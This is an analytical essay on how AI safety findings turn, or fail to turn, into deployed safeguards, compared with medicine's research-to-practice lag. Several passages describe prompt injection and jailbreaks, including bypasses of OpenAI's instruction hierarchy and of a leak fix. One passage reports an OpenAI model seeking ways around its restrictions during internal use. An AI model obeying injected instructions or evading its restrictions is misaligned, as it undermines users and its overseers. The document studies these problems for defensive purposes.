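# Why safety research findings often fail to change deployed AI products

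## The steps from a safety finding to a product safeguard

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent this. Much of it concerns products already in wide use, such as chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). A finding is any research result that gives a developer reason to change a product. A safeguard is anything in the product that prevents or limits harm. Uptake is the full process of turning a finding into a safeguard that ships, works and stays in place, which many findings never complete.

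### How developers build and protect a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the building of an AI product into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a model on it for weeks or months, during which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, they adjust the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They then combine the model with other software to make a usable system, release that system, and continue to monitor and update it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

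Developers can add safeguards at almost any of these stages. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests. They can write system instructions, a standing text that the model receives before each conversation. They can add filters, often smaller models, that check what the user types and what the model answers. They can monitor for signs of misuse, or track what an agent does over time. They can also restrict who can use a feature, or stage a release, giving the product to a small group first to find problems before everyone has it. All of these safeguards sometimes fail, so developers combine them, a practice known as defence in depth. The choice of safeguard affects whether a finding is adopted, because a team can usually change a filter or an instruction quickly, while a change to trained behaviour takes more training and may not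 carry over to the next model.

### Who looks for faults, and how

Large developers have their own safety teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Developers also contract outside testers and consult specialists. OpenAI, for example, worked with more than 170 mental health experts on one update to ChatGPT. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, as do academics, security firms and independent researchers, some of them for rewards that developers offer through "bug bounty" programmes.

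Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, to find its faults before others do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model's abilities or behaviour, which makes it easy to compare models on the same questions. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find harms that nobody has yet written a test for, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that these discoveries can become new evaluations. Developers block a release after a bad result on some evaluations and use others only to track progress.

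Developers publish part of this work in system cards, documents that describe a new model's testing and safeguards, but they keep much of it private. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that red-teaming methods differ between companies and that outsiders often cannot see the details.

### Four kinds of finding

The most concrete kind of finding is a particular failure that others can reproduce. In October 2026 security researchers found that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose all of a user's private chats to an attacker. They reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it and raised its rating to critical on 21 October, and had repaired it by 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The fix was a repair to the website, and a tester could check afterwards whether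 the attack still worked.

An evaluation score measures how often a model fails at something but does not identify the cause. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273 on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, where 1 would mean that no answer broke the company's policy. No single line of code was at fault, so OpenAI had to change the model's behaviour across a whole class of conversations. The version it launched on 3 October scored 0.926.

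Some findings are safeguard techniques that researchers have tested and found to help. An example is Constitutional AI, in which researchers fix a set of ethical principles in advance and train the model to follow them. Such a technique changes a product only once the developer accepts its drawbacks and builds it into a working training process or a live system. The drawbacks can be considerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filters need extra computing power and that methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can damage its other abilities.

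General claims about model behaviour take the most steps to turn into a fix. For instance, researchers have reported that harmful behaviour is more common when people use a chatbot in a language that was rare in its training data. A product team first has to test whether this is true of its own product, and the tests turn the claim into scores or particular failures. The claim may not hold for that product. When Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in post-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues left open whether the same is true of languages with less data.

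### Six steps

Whatever its kind, a finding has to get through six steps to become a lasting safeguard:

1. Someone reports it to a person who can act on it.
2. The developer accepts it as valid and ranks it against other problems.
3. A named person or team takes responsibility for it.
4. That team produces a fix.
5. The fix ships in the product.
6. The fix keeps working after later updates.

Reporting can go wrong even inside one company, because different people often find and repair faults. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. For outsiders, a reporting programme's rules limit which faults they can report through it. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), though the company runs private campaigns on some of them.

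Findings about model behaviour are harder to get accepted than findings about ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons. A model's answers vary, so one harmful answer does not show how likely another is. Nobody can fully explain why a given prompt produced a harmful answer, or which other prompts would. And people disagree about what counts as harm, so a developer needs a detailed policy before it can judge severity. Conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to assess for severity.

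A report that a chatbot has leaked data can be ambiguous. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him other people's personal and health information. It was hard to tell whether this was a real leak or a hallucination, meaning text the model had made up. The company's reporting channel reopened the case, validated it at the highest priority, and paid $2,000. This is the reporter's own account, but the reporting platform also lists the flaw as accepted and fixed.

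Giving someone responsibility for a finding is the step most likely to be written down but not carried out, or not written down at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies in which developers tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. One developer scored 0% for a mechanism to carry red-team findings into its analysis of risks, although it praised red teamers in its policy for surfacing "early insights". The grade covers the written policy, and staff may well pass findings on in ways the policy doesn't describe. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation has to track the problems its red team finds, rank them, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new ones, or the exercise is merely "performative".

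A fix may have several parts. In a Microsoft video-processing product, the red team found an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal resources. The product's developers updated the component and also isolated it from the network, so that a similar flaw in future would do less damage. The date of a fix can also be unclear. The security firm Radware reported a data leak in ChatGPT on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the leak, but marked the case as resolved on 3 September, The Record reported. The time from report to fix was therefore about seven or eleven weeks, depending on which date is used.

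OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found and addressed one group of failures. During limited internal use, a model that could work alone for long periods looked for ways around its restrictions. Existing tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. In a replay of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

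In this case, the finding led to a safeguard under favourable conditions. The people who saw the failures, were responsible for them, fixed them and used the model all worked for one company, which could switch the model off while it looked for a solution. A few weeks is also a short time to judge whether a fix lasts.

### How small losses add up

Medical researchers have been counting such losses for longer. *The paths from research to improved health outcomes* (Glasziou and Haynes, 2005) reports that doctors often ignore practice-changing research for years, and that even well-known best practice is often carried out poorly. It compares the route from study to patient to a leaking pipe, with some of the research lost at every stage.

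The same arithmetic works for AI products. Suppose that each of the six steps succeeds four times in five, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. The rate is only an illustration. The share of findings that get all the way through is then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

so about one finding in four becomes a lasting safeguard, although no single step looks bad. Making one step perfect raises the total only to 33%. For four findings in five to get through, every step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

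The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. A finding that is easy to confirm tends to be easy to rank, assign and repair as well. If half of all findings pass every step, and the other half pass each step three times in five, the average success rate at each step, taken over all findings, is still four in five. But 52% of findings now get through, made up of the whole easy half and under 5% of the hard half. That is twice the earlier total, even though nearly all the hard findings are lost. Because few hard findings reach the last step, about 97% of the findings that do reach it would pass, and a company that audited only that step would see little wrong.

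Improving one step can also make another worse. If a company accepts more reports without hiring more engineers, its acceptance rate will probably rise, but it will probably fix a smaller share of the reports it accepts.

Some medical evidence suggests that different kinds of recommendation fail at different steps. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines* cites a median of 36% for clinicians' self-reported adherence to guidelines. The drop-off came between adopting the advice and keeping to it for drug recommendations, but earlier, between knowing of the advice and agreeing with it, for medical management recommendations. If the four kinds of AI finding also fail at different steps, a single average success rate for each step will be misleading.

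### Three ways for uptake to fail

A developer may never receive a finding, for example because nobody on the product team reads the academic paper or because a tester sends a jailbreak to a reporting programme that doesn't accept them. A developer may also receive a finding but reject it, give it low priority, assign it to nobody, or write a fix that never ships. Even when the product does change, the harm may continue or come back. A better reporting channel helps findings reach the developer, but it doesn't make an ineffective fix work.

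Organisations are sometimes right not to act on a finding they receive. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations do not need to address every risk that red teamers identify. Not acting is a decision rather than neglect if somebody weighed the finding and can explain the choice. From outside, neglect, a considered refusal and a lost report all look the same because the product does not change. Researchers whose work changed nothing therefore often cannot tell whether it failed to reach the right people or failed to persuade them.

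Some cases are hard to classify. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes an attack that got round the protection OpenAI had added to fix a leak reported by Radware. The original finding achieved uptake if it is read as a report of one particular failure, because the reported attack stopped working. If it is read as the general claim that an agent which reads untrusted text may obey instructions hidden in it, the finding led to action without effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that developers can reduce this weakness but cannot eliminate it, so it would be unfair to count every partial fix as a failure. A reasonable test is whether the fix also stops close variants that its developers had not seen, and blocking one reported prompt achieves very little by that test.

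A better test score can be hard to interpret. On OpenAI's mental health test, the share of failing answers fell from 73% to 7%, a drop of about 90%. Yet OpenAI put the reduction in responses that fell short of its standards at 65–80%, and it cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The update very probably helped, but how much it helped ordinary users has to be measured separately.

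A fix can also work for a time and then disappear in the next model. This counts as action without effect, because uptake includes staying in place. Such losses are easy to miss unless someone reruns the old tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it disclosed in the system card that one version handled self-harm prompts that included images worse than its predecessor had, and said that it was working on improvements. The example shows that safety behaviour can worsen from one model to the next, and OpenAI knew because it had run the same test on both. It does not show that the October repair had stopped working, since that repair concerned a different test.

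## How long uptake takes in medicine and in AI

Even when a research finding leads to a safeguard, it can arrive too late for many of the people it would have protected. A lag is the time between two stated points in that process. Health researchers have tried to measure such lags for decades, and their best-known estimate is that evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. The estimate comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), a six-page review in a yearbook of medical informatics. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001) cited the review for a lag of roughly 15 to 20 years between discovering a better treatment and giving it routinely.

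### How Balas and Boren reached 17 years

Balas and Boren took nine procedures, from flu vaccination to eye examinations for people with diabetes. For each one they found a landmark trial, the study that first gave good evidence for the procedure, and a recent figure for its rate of use. Dividing the rate of use by the number of years since the trial gave an annual increase, which averaged 3.2 percentage points. They assumed that nobody used the procedure when the trial came out, and asked how long use would take to reach 50%:

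$$\frac{50}{3.2} \approx 15.6 \text{ years}$$

They then split this 15.6-year total in two. Earlier studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews, papers and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for it to get from textbooks into practice. According to Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, the headline figure is slightly longer than 15.6 years because it is measured from an earlier point, when researchers submit their paper to a journal.

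Balas and Boren do not list the year of each rate of use. They very probably used the years of the sources they cite, because those years reproduce their average of 3.2. The table shows the result of their method for each procedure separately.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use (year of source) | Points a year | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 |
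| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28.1 |
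| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 |

The results range from under 9 years to 45, so the average is a poor guide to any one procedure. Only four of the nine procedures had passed 50%. The dates for the other five are projections, and some may never have reached 50%.

The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Balas and Boren averaged the nine speeds and then converted the result into a time, which gives fast procedures more weight. Averaging the nine times instead gives about 20 years, and the median is about 18. One entry also looks wrong, since the review dates the foot-care trial to 1993 but cites a paper from 1989. Using 1989 raises the estimate from 15.6 to 16.7 years.

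A larger problem is that the method assumes a straight line, while new practices usually spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. *Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) collects later American data on mammography that show how large the error can be. A trial had shown in 1971 that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer. By 1987 about 30% of women aged 50 to 74 had had a mammogram in the past two years. A straight line from zero in 1971 through that figure would put 50% use at about 26 years after the trial, but use actually passed 50% in 1992, after 21 years. It levelled off from 1998 and stood at 72.8% in 2018. A line drawn to the 2018 figure would put 50% use at 32 years. The method therefore gives different answers for the same practice depending on the year of the survey.

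Morris and colleagues criticise the calculation on other grounds. Balas and Boren combined studies of different stages, and one of those studies put the time from trial to expert recommendation at 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues say that using the whole range changes the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23. This correction doesn't quite work, because Balas and Boren got their 9.3 years by subtraction. If findings took longer to reach textbooks, the stage after that would be shorter, and the sum would stay at 15.6 years. The split between the two stages is very uncertain, but this doesn't make the total uncertain.

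### What later studies found

Morris and colleagues searched for every study that had measured a time lag in health research. They found 23 papers, few of which were comparable. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others from publication to a clinical guideline, or from the synthesis of a chemical to the approval of a drug. Only Balas and Boren's paper measured the time until research was used in practice.

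Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but the three measured different things, so their agreement supports the figure less than it seems to. One traced medical advances in newborn care back through four generations of scientific papers, and the other gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suggest that the studies may agree partly because citation indexes, other records and people's memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure.

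Delays also varied widely around these averages. For papers cited in British guidelines, the median delay was 8 years and the range was 0 to 49. Doctors also sometimes adopted treatments without evidence that they worked. For 25 years, they widely gave lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it did so. Studies that measure only how long good evidence takes to reach practice miss such cases.

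Khan and colleagues set out to repeat Balas and Boren's measurement for cancer prevention and screening, using real data on use over time instead of a straight-line estimate. They chose five practices that each had a landmark study, a guideline and usable figures. Two of these were a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and "co-testing", which adds an HPV test to the usual smear.

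| Practice | Landmark study | Use first measured above 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1992 | 21 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1993 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV co-testing | 1999 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2016 | 14 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1992 | 13 |

Khan and colleagues report an average lag of 15 years, which they describe as a marginal improvement on 17. But they measure from publication, and Balas and Boren's figure from publication to 50% use was 15.6 years, so the lag had hardly changed when measured from the same starting point.

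Several of the individual figures depend on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. Balas and Boren measured the mammography lag from a 1982 paper with longer-term results, which gives a lag to 1992 of 10 years instead of 21. The first national figures on doctors' advice to smokers date from 1992, when the rate was already 51%, so the true lag may have been shorter than 13 years. The guideline recommending that advice came four years later. The landmark bowel cancer study tested one kind of screening, but the figures for use count three. The overall average for bowel screening also obscures differences between groups. Use passed 50% among non-Hispanic white Americans in 2005, among Black Americans in 2008 and among Hispanic Americans only in 2018, 25 years after the trial.

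Khan and colleagues chose five practices that had already succeeded. They left out lung cancer screening, which fewer than 5% of eligible people seemed to be getting, because its guidelines were too recent. They also left out cancer treatments, because new evidence replaced the old before anyone could track a treatment's uptake to 50%. Those treatments may be the better comparison for AI, where developers often replace a model within months of releasing it.

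Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, argue that researchers should stop quoting the 17-year figure. By April 2025, PubMed listed 2,237 citations of Balas and Boren. Thomson and colleagues read the 135 most recent in English and found that 77 repeated the figure and another 28 cited the paper for the general point that implementation takes too long. They object that the original paper is more nuanced than its citations, that it describes health care before smartphones and most implementation science, and that a single number makes a messy process look linear.

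The complaint about age is the weakest of these, because the two newest practices in Khan and colleagues' sample still took 14 years each. Their most useful point is that nobody has established how fast implementation should be. Whether 17 years is too long depends on the risk of the practice and the strength of the evidence. Fast uptake during the Covid-19 pandemic included the use of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as an unproven cure. Some delay allows time for testing and adaptation, and Thomson and colleagues note that a deliberate pause can make a change last longer.

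Delay still reduces the value of research. One estimate for British heart research, which Morris and colleagues cite, puts the return from health gains at 13% a year if the lag is 10 years, 9% if it is 17 years, and 6% if it is 25 years. The calculation holds everything else equal, including the quality of what reaches patients, so it does not show which parts of the lag are safe to cut.

### Measuring speed with FAST

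Implementation science, the study of how proven practices come into routine use, had long paid more attention to whether a practice was adopted than to how quickly. *FAST* (2022) proposed the Framework to Assess Speed of Translation to address this. Under the framework, anyone who reports a speed should specify whose perspective they are taking, what outcome or phase they are timing, and when observation starts and stops.

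People in different roles ask different questions about speed. *FAST* (Proctor, 2022), a lecture by the framework's lead author, gives examples. A clinician wants to know how long a new method takes to learn, a patient how long until it is available and until they feel better, and an administrator how long until it becomes routine. Someone who pays for care asks when the investment will pay off. They can therefore disagree about whether the same change was quick.

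Proctor suggests simple measures: counting the months until a set share of staff or clinics use a practice, comparing adoption at six months with adoption at a year, or timing each phase separately, such as exploration and preparation. Timing phases is the most informative when a process stalls, because it shows where, but few studies do it. The result also depends on when measurement starts. *Enhancing Impact* quotes a definition by Proctor and colleagues that starts the clock only when a synthesised recommendation, such as a guideline, warrants action. That definition would exclude most of the 6.3 years that Balas and Boren allowed for research to reach the textbooks.

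FAST also sorts the factors that may speed up or slow down uptake. Some belong to the innovation, such as its cost, its complexity, its fit with existing work and the certainty of the evidence. Others belong to the adopters, who may have little tolerance for risk or little spare capacity. The setting also matters, because an emergency or a legal mandate creates demand. So do the methods used to promote the change, some of which are inherently slow, such as winning over trusted local figures.

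*Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* (Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey, 2026) used the framework to explain why some improvements in multiple sclerosis care were adopted faster than others. Drugs for the disease took an average of 1.13 years from the publication of a trial to approval by the US regulator, and were in wide use within five years of approval. Yet clinics have been slow to adopt proven ways of moving young patients from children's to adult services, even though patients who drop out at that point may lose access to the drugs.

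Gambrah-Lyles and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ownership. A single neurologist can decide to prescribe a drug, try it on a few patients, and see the effect on scans and relapse rates. A patient's move to adult care has no single person in charge, requires coordination between two services, and shows its benefit years later in another clinic. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the outcomes were known. The drugs have the advantage on nearly every factor in the framework, so the comparison cannot show which factors mattered. FAST is more useful as a checklist for recording lags than as a way to predict them.

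### Start and end points for AI

Measuring AI uptake in the same way requires dated events. For medicine, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, collected nearly 200 possible milestones and kept 11 that had a clear date, mattered to the process and could be found in generally available records. The 11 run from the proposal for the key study, through publication and regulatory approval, to first routine use and standard practice. They allowed for stages that overlap or happen out of order, because research on a treatment often continues after doctors have started using it.

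By those criteria, outsiders may be able to date about five points in the life of an AI safeguard. Most of what happens between disclosure and first use leaves no public record, including how a developer decides to accept a finding and who will fix the problem.

| Point | Event that dates it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | First public description of the failure or method | The developer may have known for months |
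| First use | First release that the developer says includes the safeguard | An earlier version of it may already have been running |
| Coverage | Extension to all the models and users that need it | The developer may exempt some customers |
| Effect | A test of the shipped product by someone who did not build the safeguard | Testers may try only familiar attacks |
| Persistence | The same test repeated on a later model | The developer may have changed or dropped the test |

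The 50% mark works less well for AI than for medicine, where thousands of clinicians decide separately whether to change what they do. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can take a safeguard from no users to all of them in one release. A percentage is still meaningful for measuring how many developers have adopted a safeguard, or what share of all chatbot conversations it covers. A method may take three months to get into its inventor's product and many years to spread through the industry.

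### From paper to product

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers filter dangerous material. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed answers to most questions in a forbidden field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) described the method and tested its side effects on 5,000 real conversations from the company's chatbot. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

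The first release with the safeguard came about four months later. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents Claude Opus 4 as the first model deployed under a stricter set of protections. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the deployment to 22 May. The classifiers were central to these protections, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025).

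This uptake was quick, and FAST's factors suggest why. Anthropic's own safety policy served as a mandate. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon produced plans 2.53 times as good as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold, so it needed the stricter protections. It had started work on them early, when its previous model did not yet require them. Anthropic had also invented the method itself, and it paid for the extra computing.

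The four-month figure is only approximate. *Constitutional Classifiers* already contained results from live product data, so the work had begun well before the paper appeared. *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, a news article from the time of the release, reports that earlier versions of Claude had similar classifiers under a lower level of security. If so, May 2025 marks a large improvement to an existing safeguard. The classifiers also cover only a narrow class of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output the classifiers do not restrict.

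Work on the method continued after it shipped. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. Anthropic ran it for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it judged real queries but its verdicts did not affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of single queries, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points for whole conversations. The shadow deployment was a test and should not count as first use. It still illustrates why Hanney and colleagues allowed stages to overlap, because Anthropic was still reducing the extra computing the safeguard needed a year after the original paper and seven months after the first release.

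OpenAI's instruction hierarchy took a similar time to reach a product. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, and simpler tricks such as telling a chatbot to forget its previous instructions. *The instruction hierarchy* traces the weakness to models giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. The remedy is to train the model on conflicting instructions so that it learns to ignore the lower-ranking one. In tests on GPT-3.5, OpenAI found that this made the model drastically more robust.

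The Decoder dates the method to April 2024 and names GPT-4o mini as the first OpenAI model to use it. Dutta (2024) reported that the model came out in the week before 22 July, so the lag from disclosure to first use was about three months. TechRadar's *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore* described the release as the start of a rollout to OpenAI's models. Because the safeguard is trained into the model, users could get it only with a new or retrained model, so the release schedule probably accounted for part of the lag.

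The same path looks much slower if it ends when the safeguard works reliably rather than when it is released. Willison (2024) reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that, within days of the release, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini and found that the protection had little effect on common prompt injection approaches. Rehberger advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. One researcher's weekend of testing is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it shows that the safeguard did not reliably stop the attacks it was partly meant to stop.

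The instruction hierarchy reached a product in three months, but OpenAI was still trying to make it work properly a model generation later. OpenAI reports that further training on conflicting instructions raised the score of a version of GPT-5 mini from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system's instructions and the user's. Its score on conflicts between the system's instructions and the developer's stayed at 0.86. The training also made the model somewhat less useful in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

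The AI figures end at first use and the medical ones at 50% use, so dividing medicine's 15 years by these three or four months doesn't show that AI companies are 50 times faster. HPV vaccination is a fairer comparison. American regulators approved the vaccine four years after its landmark trial, and it took another ten years for use to reach half of adolescents. Even four years is far longer than four months, but trials and regulatory review, which no AI safeguard has to pass, account for much of the wait for a vaccine.

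In both AI cases, the inventor and the adopter were the same company. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose when to publish and when to ship, and a company can hold back a paper until the product is nearly ready. The lag from disclosure to first use may then be close to zero, or negative, even though the underlying work went no faster. The lag can also be negative in medicine, as it was when doctors' advice to smokers was four years ahead of the guideline.

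Safety methods invented outside an AI company probably take longer to reach its products than those invented inside. A university group that devises a better filter has to get a developer's attention, and the developer then has to reproduce the result on its own models and find out how many harmless requests the filter would block. Anthropic could measure this with 5,000 of its users' conversations, which outsiders do not have. The time from outside method to product is also harder to determine, because companies do not always say where a safeguard came from and several groups may have had the same idea. Companies often fix particular flaws reported by outsiders within days or weeks, but fixing a known flaw takes much less work than adopting somebody else's method.

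Abandoned methods are the hardest to assign dates to. When a company tries a safeguard and drops it, there may be no launch, paper or announcement to date it by, and the company has little reason to provide one. So the examples with known dates are mostly successes, at least in the sense that they shipped.

### Why nobody can state a rate of uptake

Calculating the share of AI safety findings that become lasting safeguards requires a count of all findings from the same period that gave a developer reason to act. No developer publishes that count, and many findings never leave the company.

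Even a company that wanted to publish its uptake figure would have to decide what counts as a finding. A jailbreak with fifty variants could count as one finding or fifty-one, and a weakness discovered by three teams could count as one or three. The company would also have to decide whether to include findings it was right to leave alone. Including them would make a sensible developer look negligent, but excluding them would mean the company judges for itself which of its refusals were reasonable.

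The findings that have led to product changes are also hard to count. A developer can tighten a filter on its servers without telling anyone, and may prefer to, since attackers would learn from an announcement where to look. Outsiders who see an attack stop working may not know whether the company fixed it deliberately or a routine update blocked it by chance. Failures do make news, particularly when an attack gets around a fix the company had announced.

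These biases can distort the picture badly. Let $p$ be the true share of findings that become safeguards, $a$ the share of those successes that the public hears about, and $b$ the share of failures that the public hears about. The rate that an outsider would calculate from public cases is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose a company acts on 30% of its safety findings. If one in thirty of the findings it acts on becomes public, along with one in ten of those it doesn't, the apparent rate is 12.5%. If the shares made public are instead one in five and one in fifty, the apparent rate is 81%. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real shares for any AI developer, so a collection of public cases, however large, cannot give the true rate.

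Leaving out unfinished cases also makes the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose ten methods were published two years ago, and three shipped after three, four and five months while the other seven have not shipped. The average lag for the three that shipped is four months, but the median for all ten is more than two years, and it will be infinite if most of them never ship. Khan and colleagues' average for cancer screening has this flaw, and a short average lag for AI safeguards would too if it included only methods known to have reached a product.

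Medicine has a partial solution, at least for the early stages. An ethics committee normally has to approve research on patients before it begins, so there is a list of studies that predates their results. Researchers can check years later what became of each one. Morris and colleagues describe a French study that did this for 649 research projects and found that 59% had published results. In a similar Australian study, the upper end of the range for time to publication was infinite for projects with negative or inconclusive results, because many were never published.

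AI safety research has no list of that kind. The nearest thing would be a company's internal record of red-team and evaluation results, if the company dated each finding when it arrived and kept the ones it rejected. Outsiders could build a weaker substitute by listing every safeguard method presented at a given conference and checking at fixed intervals which products had adopted each one. This list would leave out private findings, and outsiders would still depend on companies to say what their products contain.

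## Implementation frameworks and how well they fit AI companies

Even a complete record of which findings stalled, and when, would not explain why they stalled. Health researchers face the same difficulty, since people who know what works do not necessarily do it. Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues (2025), in *So what?*, call this the "know-do gap". Implementation scientists study the gap using frameworks, which are sets of defined terms that let researchers ask the same questions in different places.

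*Toward an Objective Assessment of Implementation Processes for Innovations in Health Care* contrasts three of the best-known implementation frameworks, which serve different purposes. The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) lists things that can help or hinder a new practice. Normalization Process Theory describes the work people do to make a practice routine. RE-AIM is a set of measures of success. An AI company could use all three on one safeguard, to look for obstacles, follow the work of making it routine, and measure the result.

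### CFIR: a list of barriers

CFIR dates from 2009. Its developers examined 19 widely cited theories, merged the concepts that overlapped and kept the rest, according to *Implementation science in nutrition practice*. Each item on the resulting list is called a construct, and the same construct can be a barrier in one hospital and a help in another. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, revised the list, which now has 48 constructs and 19 subconstructs in five domains:

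- The innovation is the new practice itself, including its evidence, cost and complexity, and whether people can try it on a small scale and undo it.
- The outer setting is the world around the organisation, including laws, funding, competitors and public pressure.
- The inner setting is the organisation, with its structure, communications, culture, priorities and resources.
- The individuals domain covers who has which role, and whether they have the skill, opportunity and motivation to fill it.
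- The implementation process is what people do to bring the innovation in, such as forming a team, planning and reviewing results.

Researchers use CFIR to predict or explain whether an organisation will put an innovation into use as intended. It does not cover whether the innovation then helps anyone. Researchers seem to use it more often to explain past results than to predict future ones. Kirk, Kelley and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework*, found 26 articles that made meaningful use of CFIR, and 15 of them applied it after implementation.

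The evidence for CFIR is mostly that researchers find it useful. Of the 134 published CFIR users who completed Damschroder and colleagues' survey, about 65% called it useful for designing ways to increase uptake. But 58% thought it at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% thought it easy for non-researchers to use. The respondents had all persisted with CFIR long enough to publish, so their answers probably make it look better than it is. The survey also doesn't show that a CFIR assessment made in advance predicts which projects will succeed.

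### RE-AIM: five measures of success

RE-AIM stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. The table adapts the definitions in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) to a chatbot safeguard.

| Measure | Question in health care | Question for a chatbot safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What share of the intended people take part, and are they typical? | What share of the conversations that need the safeguard pass through it? |
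| Effectiveness | How much does it help, and does it do any harm? | How often does it prevent a harmful answer, and how often does it spoil a harmless one? |
| Adoption | What share of clinics and staff take it up? | What share of companies or product teams take it up? |
| Implementation | Do staff deliver it as intended, and at what cost? | Does the shipped version match the tested one, and what does it cost to run? |
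| Maintenance | Do the benefits last at least six months, and does the organisation keep the practice? | Does it still work after later updates? |

Effectiveness includes harm because a successful intervention can have bad side effects. Brownson and colleagues give the example of smokeless stoves in Africa, which reduce lung disease but may expose families to more mosquitoes, since smoke repels them.

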